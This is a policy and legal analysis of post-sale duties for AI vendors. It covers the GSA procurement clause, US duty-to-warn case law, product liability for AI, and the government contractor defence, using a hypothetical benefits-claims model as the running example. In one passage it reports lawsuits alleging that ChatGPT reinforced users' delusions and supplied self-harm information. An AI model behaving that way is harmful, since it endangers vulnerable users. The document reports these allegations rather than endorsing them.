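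Zava gives a real example of the timing. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that one version of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model would retire on 30 November, 61 days later. An integrator that waited the full five business days would have told its customers on 7 October, leaving them 54 days. That is enough for a 30-day trial if the successor is already available, and Anthropic's notice included a recommended successor. But these terms don't require the developer to give 61 days' notice. If the developer gave only ten, the integrator could comply by passing the notice on promptly, and the agency would still have too little time for the trial.

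### Testing, suspension and repair

The government may run its own automated tests on the system as its staff use it, checking for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. Testing the deployed system is valuable because an integrator's instructions and filters can change how a model behaves, and laboratory tests of the model alone would not detect those changes.

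The March version required the contractor to provide the tools for these tests, but the final version requires only "best efforts" to provide them. American courts disagree on whether "best efforts" requires more than "reasonable efforts", and if so, how much more. A contractor that supplies a poor testing interface may therefore meet the requirement if it can show that it tried.

The bigger limit is that the government has a right to test the system, but nobody is required to. That right is worth little to the benefits agency if none of its staff can design a benchmark. The March draft also required the contractor to evaluate the system's outputs regularly against verified facts, but excluded outputs produced for the government. The contractor could have checked whether its model was generally truthful about medicine without ever looking at how it sorted benefits claims.

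The data rules also make it harder for a developer to find and fix faults. The March draft restricted human review of government data to what was strictly necessary for providing the system or responding to incidents. The developer could use feedback containing government data only to perform that contract. So if an examiner sent it twenty misjudged multiple sclerosis files, the developer could use them to help that agency but not to improve the model for the other nine. The final text adds a category called "government usage context", which covers records generated by the government's use of the model that reveal how the government works. An error log from the claims system could well fall within it.

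There are good reasons for these rules, since claimants did not hand over their medical records so that a company could improve its product, and a log of military or police queries could reveal a great deal. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman, whose suggestion at a GSA hearing in July closely resembles the new definition, describes a tension between protecting sensitive information and keeping the product working well. In the multiple sclerosis case, the agency could reduce that tension by describing the pattern of errors without sending any files. The developer could then build artificial test cases and warn everyone else.

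If the system performs badly, the government can suspend its use at any time. The earlier drafts allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with the problem, so this is one term that became stricter for contractors. It gives the agency a quick way to stop further harm, but an agency that has moved the staff who sorted its files to other work will hesitate to use it.

The clause seems to lack a plain duty to repair. The March draft required the contractor to set up a channel through which the government could report concerns and request changes, but not to make the changes. The final terms that Will and Zava describe do not add such a duty. Contractors must provide guidance, documentation and technical capability where compliance depends on how the agency configures the model, which is closer to technical support than to repair. An agency that wants faults corrected within a fixed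 time still has to negotiate for that in its own order.

### Paying for the exit and deleting the data

If an order is terminated for cause, meaning the contractor failed to do what it promised, the government can recover some of the cost of removing the system. Under the March draft, contractors were liable for all reasonable decommissioning costs, but only if the termination was for breaking the "Unbiased AI Principles", and they had no set period to fix the problem first. In June the GSA added written notice and a cap, which Crowell & Moring regard as a meaningful improvement for contractors.

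The final cap is 25% of the affected order. On a $4 million order, the benefits agency can recover at most $1 million, none of which goes to the claimants who waited. If hiring back file sorters, moving the data and testing a new product costs $1.5 million, the agency has to find the other $500,000 itself, and it may decide to keep a mediocre system instead. The cap gives suppliers a predictable maximum loss, which probably matters most to small ones.

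When the contract ends, the contractor must permanently delete the government's data and anything it developed specially for the government, unless the government directs otherwise. Zava quotes the final text as including "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches", along with copies, backups and derivatives. The contractor must document the deletion in writing.

Deletion protects claimants' privacy, but it can destroy the evidence of a fault. If the agency switches supplier in June and a doctor notices in September that patients with multiple sclerosis waited far too long, the developer may no longer have the customised model or the records that would explain why. The March draft required tools for exporting data, including conversation histories, before deletion. An agency should export its logs and test results before the contract closes, and if a dispute looks likely,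 it should tell the contractor in writing to keep the model too.

### Other public contracts

The Office of Management and Budget, which sets management policy for US federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-22 on buying AI in April 2025. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* links the GSA's ban on training models with government data to this memorandum. M-25-22 also tells agencies to include ongoing testing and monitoring in their contracts and to require notice before a vendor adds new AI features. Advance notice is more useful to an agency than notice within seven days of discovering that a change was harmful. But because the memorandum is addressed to agencies, a developer owes nothing under it until an agency puts the terms into a contract. The memorandum also does not apply to national security systems.

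The European Union's model contractual clauses for AI procurement, updated in March 2025, come closer to a duty to repair. They are voluntary, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. The high-risk version, which follows the EU's AI Act, requires the supplier to manage risks throughout the system's life, keep its documentation current and take corrective action if the system does not meet the agreed requirements. This would suit the multiple sclerosis fault better, because the supplier's duty depends on whether the system meets those requirements, not on whether something changed. But the clauses leave liability, acceptance and payment to the main contract, so a public body that copies them still has to decide what happens if the supplier does nothing.

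American defence agreements vary much more. Under the "other transaction" agreements of 2025, support, updates and reporting depend on what each company negotiated. A company may be able to change part of what it delivered, as OpenAI says it can with its classifiers, but that does not oblige it to repair the model or tell the department about a fault found elsewhere.

### Can contracts do the work of regulation?

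In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman argues that regulation by contract binds only the companies that sign, that enforcement comes late, and that the parties can renegotiate the terms under pressure. She was writing about military AI, but the GSA clause is a fair test of her argument because it is a civilian contract clause drafted with two rounds of public comment.

Her point about signatories is partly weaker here. The GSA uses the same clause with every company that sells it a language model, so the clause's reach is closer to that of a regulation than of a single negotiated deal. It still doesn't cover a state benefits office that buys the same model under its own contract. If a developer learns of a fault from one federal agency, whether it must notify a given customer depends on its contract with that customer. The claimants generally cannot enforce any of these duties because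 they are not parties to the contracts.

Her argument about timing is stronger. The government can suspend a system, terminate an order or decline to renew, but only after someone notices a problem, and the contractor's duty to give notice starts only once it has identified a harmful change. A regulator could inspect a developer's testing before any agency complained, but a contracting officer managing dozens of purchases is unlikely to do that, even where the contract would allow it.

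The drafting history gives some support to her worry about pressure. The March draft required contractors to provide testing tools and take responsibility for the companies behind them. By September, both duties were qualified by "best efforts". The March draft would also have let the parties to an individual order revise the whole paragraph on change management, including the seven-day notice and the trial period for new models. A large supplier could have asked for such revisions in exchange for a discount. Because the clause is a deviation, the GSA can rescind it much more easily than it could repeal a regulation.

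Some of the retreat was sensible. An integrator can't control when another company retires a model, and a promise it can't keep doesn't help the agency. Tillipman greeted the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles" with "Hallelujah" and called the requirement technically and contractually unworkable.

The government can also apply pressure. An executive order from July 2025 still requires agencies to buy only models that follow those principles, and the final text keeps the test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what the phrase means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology considers the final version much less open to political misuse than the drafts, but thinks an official could still use it to try to "force the hand of a vendor". A developer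 that depends on renewals may find it hard to refuse a request to change its model's politics, or to distinguish it from a request to fix a fault.

The case for contracts is that they are quick, specific and already enforceable. The GSA took 227 days to go from a first draft to a clause in force. An agency that wants 30 days to test a new model can put that number in the contract, whereas a statute covering every kind of AI would probably have to use a vaguer term such as "adequate time". The government can also act on a broken promise without first persuading a court that software is a product or that the developer was negligent. Allenhöfer's proposal for military supply contracts relies on the same advantages.

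That is a strong case for using contracts now, especially for duties that depend on the details of one agency's work, such as trial periods, test tools and what happens to the data. The case is much weaker for warnings about faults that many customers share. The GSA could fix part of this with a small amendment extending the seven-day notice to serious faults that a contractor discovers in an unchanged model. The benefits agency would then hear about the multiple sclerosis problem in month ten. The state benefits office running the same model would still hear nothing unless its own contract or the general law required the developer to warn it.

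## The duty to warn about defects found after sale

Many American states require a seller that learns of a serious danger in its product after the sale to take reasonable steps to warn the people using it, even if the contract doesn't mention warnings. Lawyers call this the post-sale duty to warn. Judges developed it in cases about cars and farm machines, and mostly refused to add a duty to repair or recall the product. It is still unsettled whether the duty to warn applies to a company that supplies an AI model.

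### The Buick brakes

Leon Friend's 1953 Buick lost its brakes on 17 January 1954. The next morning he drove it to his dealer, relying on the emergency brake and using his wife's car ahead of him as a bumper. He discussed the brakes with the assistant service manager, Clifford Wentworth. A few minutes later Wentworth forgot about the brakes, got in to move the car and hit Robert Comstock, a mechanic, who lost his leg.

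Buick, a division of General Motors, had known about the problem for months. A sealing ring in the brake cylinder hardened with time and cold, which let the fluid escape. Buick sent its dealers a bulletin about brake trouble in November 1953 and made nearly 8,000 repair kits available by the end of the year. It told dealers to fix any 1953 model that came in, at Buick's expense, but nobody told the owners. Wentworth testified that Buick's service department had not let him send letters: "It was a hush thing." Buick's general service manager said that contacting owners was the dealers' job and that Buick didn't know who all the owners were.

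The trial judge ruled for General Motors because Wentworth's own negligence had come between the company's conduct and the injury. The Michigan Supreme Court reversed and ordered a new trial. In *Comstock v. General Motors Corp*, Justice Edwards (1959) reasoned that a manufacturer must warn buyers of a danger it knows about when it sells a product, so it must also warn them promptly if it discovers a hidden, life-threatening defect shortly afterwards. This duty applied even if Buick had designed and tested the brakes with proper care. General Motors argued that a warning would have made no difference, since Friend already knew that his brakes had failed. Edwards replied that Friend looked after his car and, if warned, would probably have had the brakes repaired before they failed. He also found that General Motors could have foreseen Wentworth's negligence, because people often forget things.

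A developer that sells through an integrator is in much the same position as Buick was with its dealers. Telling only the integrator about a fault may not be enough. An agency examiner's carelessness would not necessarily excuse the developer either.

### Warning without recall

Ryan Patton's father bought a 28-foot field cultivator in 1977. Hydraulic pressure and a lock pin held up its two folding wings. In April 1990 Patton stood under a raised wing and pulled out the pin, and the wing fell on him. The manufacturer, Hutchinson Wil-Rich, knew of similar accidents going back to about 1983. That year a competitor, Deere, began a mandatory programme to make similar machines safer. Wil-Rich's head of engineering learned of the programme a few years later and thought it an acceptable risk to leave his own company's machines unmodified. Wil-Rich accepted these facts only for the sake of argument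 at this stage of the case.

A federal court asked the Kansas Supreme Court what state law required of a manufacturer that learns of a defect after sale. In *Patton v. Hutchinson Wil-Rich Mfg. Co.*, Justice Six (1993) gave "a qualified yes" to a duty to warn and rejected duties to retrofit or recall. Once a manufacturer learns of a life-threatening hazard that was in the product from the start but that it could not have foreseen, it must act reasonably to warn buyers it can readily trace. Courts should consider how severe and how likely the harm is, how many people and machines are involved, what it would cost to find the users, the type of product and industry, and whether the manufacturer has tried to correct the problem in some other way. The manufacturer has a reasonable time to issue the warning, but the court did not set a number of days.

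Wil-Rich objected that such duties would punish companies for making durable machines, because a cultivator that wears out in a few years creates fewer obligations. The court dealt with this partly by making the duty depend on the circumstances, including how long ago the sale was. It left recalls to government agencies and the legislature, which can weigh the cost of locating and modifying a whole product line better than a court that sees one accident.

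Two years later, in Michigan, another plaintiff, Michael Gregory, tried to extend the Buick ruling from a duty to warn to a duty to repair. He had crushed his thumb in a press brake, a sheet-metal bending machine that Cincinnati Incorporated had built in 1964. The trial judge told the jury that a manufacturer that learns of a design defect after the sale must take reasonable action to correct it, and the jury awarded Gregory $1 million.

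The Michigan Supreme Court ordered a new trial in *Gregory v. Cincinnati Inc*, where Justice Riley (1995) held that there was no continuing duty to repair or recall. If the machine was defective in 1964, Gregory could already recover in full, and a further duty would only confuse jurors with evidence about later safety devices. If it was not defective in 1964, making the company pay for not adding later inventions would discourage it from inventing them. A separate opinion accepted that reasonable care may sometimes require more than a warning, but found that it did not here, because the danger was well known when Cincinnati built the machine.

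Riley's point about full recovery is sound for compensation but less convincing for prevention, since paying Gregory does not protect the next person who uses the machine. Still, most American courts agree with the result. Bexis (2024), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device companies, lists rulings from dozens of states in which courts refused to impose a duty to recall products ranging from toasters to forklifts.

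Riley left room for an exception if the manufacturer takes on the job of repair or has a special, controlling relationship with the product's owner. In earlier cases, United Aircraft had agreed to examine an aircraft for possible catastrophic failures, and Bell Helicopter had undertaken to replace older rotor blades. Cincinnati had made only two service calls in about twenty years and sent roughly thirty mailings, which fell well short of the exception. A developer that hosts a model for an agency runs the product every day and can change it remotely. A lawyer arguing for a duty to repair would probably start with this exception.

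### The Restatement's two tests

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, scholars and lawyers, publishes "Restatements" that summarise the law for courts. Its 1998 *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* covers warnings in section 10 and recalls in section 11.

Under section 10, a seller is liable for harm to people or property if it gave no warning after the sale and a reasonable seller would have given one. A reasonable seller would warn when all four of these conditions hold:

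1. The seller is aware, or ought to be, of a substantial danger that the product will injure people or damage property.
2. The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
3. The warning can reach those people effectively, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

Section 11 is much narrower. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order under a statute or regulation specifically requires the recall, or if the seller has begun one voluntarily. Even then, the seller is liable only if it failed to act reasonably in carrying out the recall.

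Each state decides whether to follow a Restatement. According to Wilson Elser's *Revisiting the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (2016), many states recognise the duty to warn through court decisions, statutes or both. Riker Danzig's *After The Sale* describes a New Jersey statute that covers dangers a manufacturer discovers, or should discover, after the product leaves its control. Bexis lists Illinois among the states that reject the duty. New Hampshire had no precedent either way, but the federal district court there held that this did not necessarily rule out such a claim, and turned to section 10. Even the two professors who drafted the Restatement were wary of post-sale warning, calling it a "monster duty" (quoted in Ross, 2003, *Analyzing Manufacturers' Duties with Respect to Post-Sale Safety Improvements*).

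### A fault found a year after handover

Suppose a year after handover, the developer of the benefits agency's claims model runs new tests and finds that the model misreads the records of people with multiple sclerosis. Ten agencies use the same version.

The developer clearly knows about the fault. It is harder to say whether the fault poses a substantial risk of harm to people or property, and this is the condition most likely to defeat a claim. A late payment alone will probably not count, but a claimant who relapses because she cannot afford her medicine has suffered physical harm. Kansas courts would also ask whether the hazard is life-threatening, and a slow queue will threaten the lives of only a few people.

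If the developer had run no tests, a claimant would have to argue that it should have known about the defect. The Restatement's official comments, which Judge Lally-Green reprinted in *DeSantis v. Frick Co* (1999), describe constant monitoring of products in the field as usually too burdensome to require. But a seller with reasonable grounds to suspect a hidden risk may have to investigate, especially if the risk is grave. A few complaints from examiners about the same illness would probably give the developer those grounds.

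The second condition is easy to meet. The developer has ten customers and knows their addresses, whereas Buick had to find thousands of car owners. The agencies are unlikely to know about the fault, because each sees only a few of the misread files. The developer cannot identify the claimants, but a warning can go instead to whoever is able to reduce the risk. If the developer published the model's weights and cannot contact users directly, the comments allow a public announcement.

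An agency can also act on the warning the same day by sending every multiple sclerosis file to an examiner, which satisfies the third condition. A warning that passes through an integrator is less certain to reach the agency. Lally-Green recounts a Pennsylvania case in which an engine maker told a helicopter manufacturer about a defective oil pump, and the manufacturer never told the helicopter's owner. Two people died in a crash. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that the helicopter manufacturer should have passed on the warning, and the engine maker was liable too because its pump was defective.

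The fourth condition is a version of Learned Hand's formula, with the warning as the precaution. The following figures are invented but plausible. Each of the ten agencies processes 40,000 claims a year, and 1% come from people with multiple sclerosis, for a total of 4,000. The model puts a fifth of these claims in the wrong queue, so 800 people wait months too long. One in fifty of them goes without treatment and has a serious relapse, at a cost of $100,000. The expected harm is therefore 16 relapses, or $1.6 million, a year.

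Suppose a warning prevents three quarters of the harm, or $1.2 million. The developer spends $60,000 confirming the fault, writing the notice and answering questions, and the agencies spend $50 rereading each of the 4,000 files. The table also shows what happens if the developer is only 25% sure the fault is real, and if it has only one customer.

| Situation | Expected harm prevented in a year | Developer's cost | Agencies' cost |
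|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agencies, fault confirmed | $1,200,000 | $60,000 | $200,000 |
| Ten agencies, developer 25% sure | $300,000 | $60,000 | $200,000 |
| One agency, fault confirmed | $120,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 |

The warning is worth giving in every row, even after counting the agencies' work, though the margin is much smaller in the second and third rows. With ten agencies and a confirmed fault, the harm prevented would just cover the developer's own cost if the chance of a relapse were one in a thousand instead of one in fifty. Once the developer has confirmed the fault, each month of silence adds about $100,000 in expected harm, which is more than the whole notice costs. A developer that is only 25% sure of the fault could reasonably spend two weeks on further tests before giving the warning, but not six months.

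The calculation leaves out the other 784 people, who lose months of income but don't relapse, because their losses don't count under section 10. Those losses still matter morally, and an agency would surely want to know about them.

### Old defects and better methods

In 1993 a valve burst on an industrial freezer that the Frick Company had sold in 1964, and the escaping ammonia killed a worker, Angela DeSantis. Since the mid-1980s, manufacturers had been fitting new freezers with a drain that made such accidents less likely, but Frick had not told its old customers. The Pennsylvania court refused to adopt section 10 and ruled for Frick. It held that a seller is liable only if the product was defective when it left the seller, and that a company that sold a sound freezer has no duty to tell customers about later improvements. The dissenting judge thought Frick should have warned its customers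 because it knew of both the danger and the remedy from its trade association.

Kansas and Michigan both distinguish a defect that existed at the time of sale from a safer method discovered later. Section 10 can apply to a product that was not defective when sold, but its drafters thought a duty to warn after every design improvement would be too burdensome.

The multiple sclerosis fault looks much more like Buick's sealing ring than Frick's missing drain, because the model misread those files on its first day of use and the fault was only discovered later. A successor that reads handwriting slightly better is like the drain, so the developer who releases it owes the agency no warning about the old version. A model that goes wrong because doctors have since adopted a new test falls between the two cases. Nothing was wrong at handover, so courts in Pennsylvania and Michigan would probably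 find no duty to warn, but a court that follows section 10 could still find one if the risk is serious enough.

A developer might reasonably object to a duty to announce every weakness, on the grounds that every statistical model makes mistakes and that finding a new pattern among them is scientific progress, not the discovery of a defect. The objection is weaker when the weakness is serious, because the Kansas rule was designed for hazards that nobody could have foreseen at the sale. These can include faults that were already in the system but were found later with a new test.

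The developer's better argument is that no available method could have produced a model without this fault, so the model was never defective. But if a few hundred more multiple sclerosis files in the training data would have fixed the fault, and a careful developer would have known to include them, then under Riley's reasoning the developer would be liable for the original design, whether or not it later sent a warning.

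### Is an AI model a product?

Sections 10 and 11 apply to sellers of products. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that its chatbot was software, not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, let the case continue. She treated the app as a product for claims that arise from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

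That distinction should help someone suing over a claims model, since putting a file in the wrong queue is closer to a mechanical failure than to an expression of ideas. Conway also let a claim proceed against Google as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology and helped integrate its models into the app. A developer whose model sits inside an integrator's product could face a similar claim. But this was one trial judge's ruling on a motion to dismiss, when courts assume the plaintiff's allegations are true.

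Later cases have not settled the question. In February 2026, Judge Murphy coordinated a group of California lawsuits against OpenAI in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Murphy, 2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports twelve lawsuits, which allege that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions or gave them information about harming themselves. Coordinating the cases does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product, despite the proceeding's name. In April, a federal judge refused to pause another wrongful death case against OpenAI, but Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) shows that the dispute was about overlap with state proceedings.

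Plaintiffs may be able to win without settling whether an AI model is a product. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, although the court would not extend product liability to those features, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Failure to warn after a sale is also mainly a question of negligence, so a claimant might still bring a negligence claim even if a judge decides that a model is not a product. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting, arguing partly that ChatGPT cannot be a product. A developer that supplies the government may also have the government contractor defence, which protects suppliers from some lawsuits over products built to government specifications.

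### The European directive and the American bills

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so the old rules still apply to a model sold in 2025. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It loses that defence if the defect comes from its software updates, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, and the cause was within its control. Being able to supply updates counts as control. A developer that found the multiple sclerosis fault and could correct it, but did nothing, would therefore struggle to argue that its responsibility ended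 at handover.

The directive goes further than the American cases, which mostly require only a warning. It makes the manufacturer liable for harm that results from not issuing updates, though it does not order anyone to issue them. But it covers only certain harms to individuals, mainly death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss. Financial loss or discrimination alone is not enough, so the directive helps a claimant whose benefits arrive four months late no more than American law does.

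In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products under federal law and allow people to sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. In autumn 2026, several senators from both parties called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when the models are misused, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None of these proposals is law. The AI LEAD Act would most help a claimant with multiple sclerosis, because it directly addresses product status and warnings.

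### Do lawsuits bring earlier warnings?

These cases provide limited evidence on whether legal pressure leads companies to warn owners. Wil-Rich put new warning labels on newly built cultivators in 1988 but did not contact the owners of older ones. In May 1993 a cultivator wing fell on Leo Lovick, an Iowa farmer. The Kansas court announced a manufacturer's duty to warn that October. In 1994 Wil-Rich began notifying owners of older machines and offered them a safety-latch kit, according to LexPlug's *Lovick v. Wil-Rich*. This was about eleven years after the first known accidents. Legal pressure may well have prompted the change, but so may the injuries themselves. Deere had acted in 1983, a decade before the Kansas ruling.

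Juries can also punish a manufacturer that stays silent by awarding punitive damages. According to the trade publication In Compliance Magazine, most of these awards in the past rested on a jury's belief that the manufacturer had done too little after the sale. This gives a company that knows about a fault a strong reason to act.

Other parts of the law reward companies for knowing or doing less. In the freezer case, Lally-Green noted that the claim would have failed even under section 10, partly because a fire had destroyed most of Frick's customer records and it could not have identified the users. Frick lost its records by accident, but a developer that never kept a customer list could make the same argument. Under section 11, a company can be liable for handling a voluntary recall badly, but usually not for failing to start one. A warning does not cancel liability for the original defect,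 so a cautious lawyer may see a notice to ten agencies as admitting the defect to each of them.

Courts and legislatures have tried to reduce this problem. A Kansas statute generally keeps evidence of later safety improvements out of court so that companies aren't discouraged from making them. Wil-Rich argued that the statute should also exclude evidence of what it had learned after the sale. The Kansas Supreme Court disagreed, because this would have let a manufacturer that knew of repeated life-threatening accidents, and warned nobody, keep evidence of them from the jury.

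Ramakrishnan's concern that liability discourages companies from investigating applies particularly to AI. A developer can decide not to test its model on multiple sclerosis files, and an outsider would struggle to show why. Courts traditionally require manufacturers of prescription drugs and medical devices to keep testing and monitoring them with reasonable care after the sale. If courts applied the same rule to a model that decides how long sick people wait for money, a developer would gain much less by not checking for defects.

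## When selling to the government shields the seller from lawsuits

A company that sells a defective product to the US government can sometimes avoid liability it would have faced had it sold the same product to a private buyer. The government contractor defence protects a supplier from state-law claims over a design that the government approved. To qualify, the supplier must have told the government about the dangers it knew of, so the defence encourages suppliers to disclose dangers, but mainly before the sale.

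### The helicopter hatch

On 27 April 1983 a Marine Corps helicopter crashed off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. David Boyle, the copilot, survived the impact but could not get out, and drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, arguing that the escape hatch opened outwards, so water pressure made it useless under water, and that other equipment obstructed the handle. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court ruled for Sikorsky.

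In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court voted five to four to approve the appeals court's rule. It sent the case back only because the appeals court might have decided factual questions that the jury should have decided.

No statute gives suppliers this protection. Justice Scalia reasoned that the federal government has a unique interest in buying its equipment, and that lawsuits against suppliers would affect that interest because suppliers would either refuse to build what the government specified or raise their prices. But state law gives way only if it conflicts significantly with a federal policy. Scalia found that policy in the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence but exempts "discretionary" decisions. Choosing a military design is discretionary because it can mean trading some safety for combat effectiveness.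 If a jury could make Sikorsky pay damages over a hatch design the government had chosen, the government would end up paying through higher prices.

A supplier has to meet three conditions:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to those specifications.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

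Scalia gave two examples of purchases that would usually fall outside the defence. If an official orders stock helicopters by model number, the government has no real interest in which way their hatches open. And if a contract for an air conditioner specifies only cooling capacity, the manufacturer can meet the contract and still include a safety feature that state law requires.

Justice Brennan, in dissent, thought only Congress could create such a defence. He warned that government approval might be "perhaps no more than a rubber stamp" from an official without the expertise to notice a defect. Sikorsky would be immune for a defect it had missed, even if any competent engineer would have found it. Brennan also expected the defence to spread to civilian purchases such as mail vans.

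The majority's test refers to military equipment, but Justice Alito wrote in a 2026 dissent that the analysis would have been the same for a civilian agency. A developer that sells a model for handling claims to a federal benefits agency might therefore try to use the defence. Its case would be much weaker if it sold the model to a state benefits office, because the defence rests on the federal government's interest in its own purchases.

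### The Army's earplugs

In July 1999, Aearo, a company 3M later acquired, began selling the US military a double-ended earplug. One end blocked steady noise, and the other softened gunfire but let the wearer hear speech. Four months later, Aearo realized it had never tested how well the earplug blocked sound.

A July 2000 internal report on the tests recorded that the earplug was too short to fit properly, especially in medium and large ear canals, and could loosen without the wearer noticing. The testers got acceptable results only by folding back the flanges on the unused end, which was not how Aearo had designed the earplug to be worn. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *In re 3M Combat Arms Earplug Products Liability Litigation* (2020), Aearo never shared the report with the Army. Nobody outside the company saw it until 2014, when 3M had to produce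 it in a lawsuit brought by its competitor Moldex-Metric. 3M then discontinued the earplug. The two sides still disputed what else Aearo had told the government about its tests.

Service members sued 3M over hearing damage they blamed on its earplugs. 3M denied that the earplugs were defective and invoked the government contractor defence, arguing that it had designed them in close collaboration with the military, according to the Star Tribune's *Judge rules against key 3M defense in earplug lawsuit* (2020). Judge Casey Rodgers rejected the defence in July 2020.

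Her main reason was that Aearo had never had a contract with the Army to design the earplug. The Army placed orders without a supply contract until 2006, and the one it signed then did not cover the design either. She also found that the Army had never approved precise specifications. Doug Ohlin, who managed the Army's hearing programme, had told Aearo that its first sample was too long for the standard carrying case and got in the way of the Kevlar helmet. Aearo decided for itself how to shorten it. The company had nearly thirty pages of detailed drawings and descriptions but showed none of them to the Army. Ohlin found the second sample acceptable, but Rodgers held that accepting a product is not the same as reviewing its design. She contrasted this with a case about a fighter aircraft, where Air Force engineers had examined the blueprints and held three formal reviews before production.

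The defence had already failed, so Rodgers did not decide whether Aearo had adequately warned the Army. If Army engineers had studied and approved the drawings, the outcome might have depended on the hidden report.

Courts treat the defence differently when a supplier is accused of failing to warn people. In the federal appeals circuit that includes Florida, the defence blocks such a claim only if the government contract forbids the warning or prescribes warnings that significantly conflict with what state law requires. Some other circuits use a version of the three conditions from the helicopter case: the government considered and approved particular warnings, the supplier gave those warnings, and the supplier told the government about dangers that only the supplier knew of.

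3M argued that Ohlin had told Aearo to leave instructions out of bulk shipments because military audiologists would train each person. Rodgers replied that Aearo could still have printed a warning on the outside of the boxes. Ohlin's request also concerned where the instructions went, not which dangers they mentioned. Rodgers concluded that 3M would lose under either approach.

Moldex-Metric had separately accused 3M of defrauding the government, and 3M settled that case in July 2018 for $9.1 million. In August 2023, 3M agreed to pay about $6 billion to settle the service members' lawsuits, without admitting liability. The private lawsuits, which the defence would have blocked, cost 3M more than 600 times as much, so a supplier that can count on the defence has much less to lose by staying silent.

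### Dangers that surface after the purchase

Scalia included the duty to warn the government because the defence would otherwise encourage suppliers to hide risks. A supplier could lose the contract by telling an official about a danger, but would face no liability for staying silent. He wanted the official to know about the risks when choosing the design.

That reasoning leaves a gap for dangers discovered later. Suppose a federal agency approves detailed specifications for its claims model, and ten months after handover the developer finds that the model misjudges claims involving multiple sclerosis. The developer could not have disclosed this before approval, so on the narrowest reading of the rule it met the condition and keeps its protection against a claim over the design, even if it now says nothing. Yet it has the same incentive to stay silent that worried Scalia, since a warning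 might lose it the renewal.

When the Army placed its first order for the earplugs, Aearo had no damaging report to disclose. Aearo wrote the report a year later, and the Army kept buying the earplugs for more than a decade. A lawyer for the service members could argue that every later order was a new decision the Army made without information that Aearo had. This argument is strong for earplugs the Army bought after July 2000 and weaker for those it already had. If an agency licenses an AI model by the year, each renewal would be a natural time to ask what the developer had disclosed.

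A supplier can also strengthen its defence by telling the government about a fault after delivery. Rodgers described a case about an Air Force training aircraft in which rods in the rudder system could bend and break. After learning of the problem, the Air Force ordered replacement rods of the same design. An appeals court treated this as an informed government decision, which helped the manufacturer. Similarly, if the benefits agency learns of the multiple sclerosis fault and chooses to keep the model while examiners reread the affected files, the developer can argue that the government knowingly accepted the remaining risk.

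The separate rules for failure to warn fill part of the gap. Few contracts forbid a supplier to tell its own customer about a new danger, so a developer would struggle to show that the government made it stay silent. But the injured person must still show that state law required a warning after the sale, and not every state requires one. Secrecy is a harder problem because a classified contract might stop the developer from warning other customers about a fault it discovered in that work, and a court might accept this as a conflict with state law. Secrecy would rarely be a reason not to tell the agency itself, though.

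### Parts the Navy added

In the Supreme Court case *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), the danger came from something the government added to the product. Five companies had made pumps, blowers and turbines for Navy ships. The equipment needed asbestos insulation or parts to work properly, but the companies delivered much of it without asbestos, and the Navy added the asbestos later. Two veterans who had worked on the ships developed cancer. They and their wives sued the equipment makers, partly because the asbestos suppliers had gone bankrupt.

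Justice Kavanaugh, writing for six justices, held that a manufacturer must warn users if its product requires another part and it knows, or has reason to know, that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use. The duty applies only if the manufacturer has no reason to think that users will realise the danger. Kavanaugh rejected a broader duty to warn about every foreseeable combination, because manufacturers would have to imagine them all and users would get too many warnings.

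Both the majority and the dissent cited Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents*, but they disagreed about who could most easily prevent the harm. Justice Kavanaugh, for the majority, thought that a turbine maker often knows more about the turbine and insulation combined than a company that makes insulation for many uses. Justice Gorsuch, in dissent, thought that the maker of the dangerous part is best placed to warn, and that sharing the duty weakens that maker's incentive to do so. He also asked when the turbine maker's duty would end if safer materials became available.

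The ruling covers only maritime cases, and the Court did not consider the contractor defence. Still, its reasoning would fit some AI systems. Suppose the claims model can read paper files only through a scanning tool that the agency buys elsewhere, and the developer knows that such tools often garble drug names. The developer should tell the agency. If the agency instead chooses to connect the model to a fraud database that the model doesn't need, the developer would have no duty under this rule to predict what might go wrong.

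### Soldiers and the battlefield

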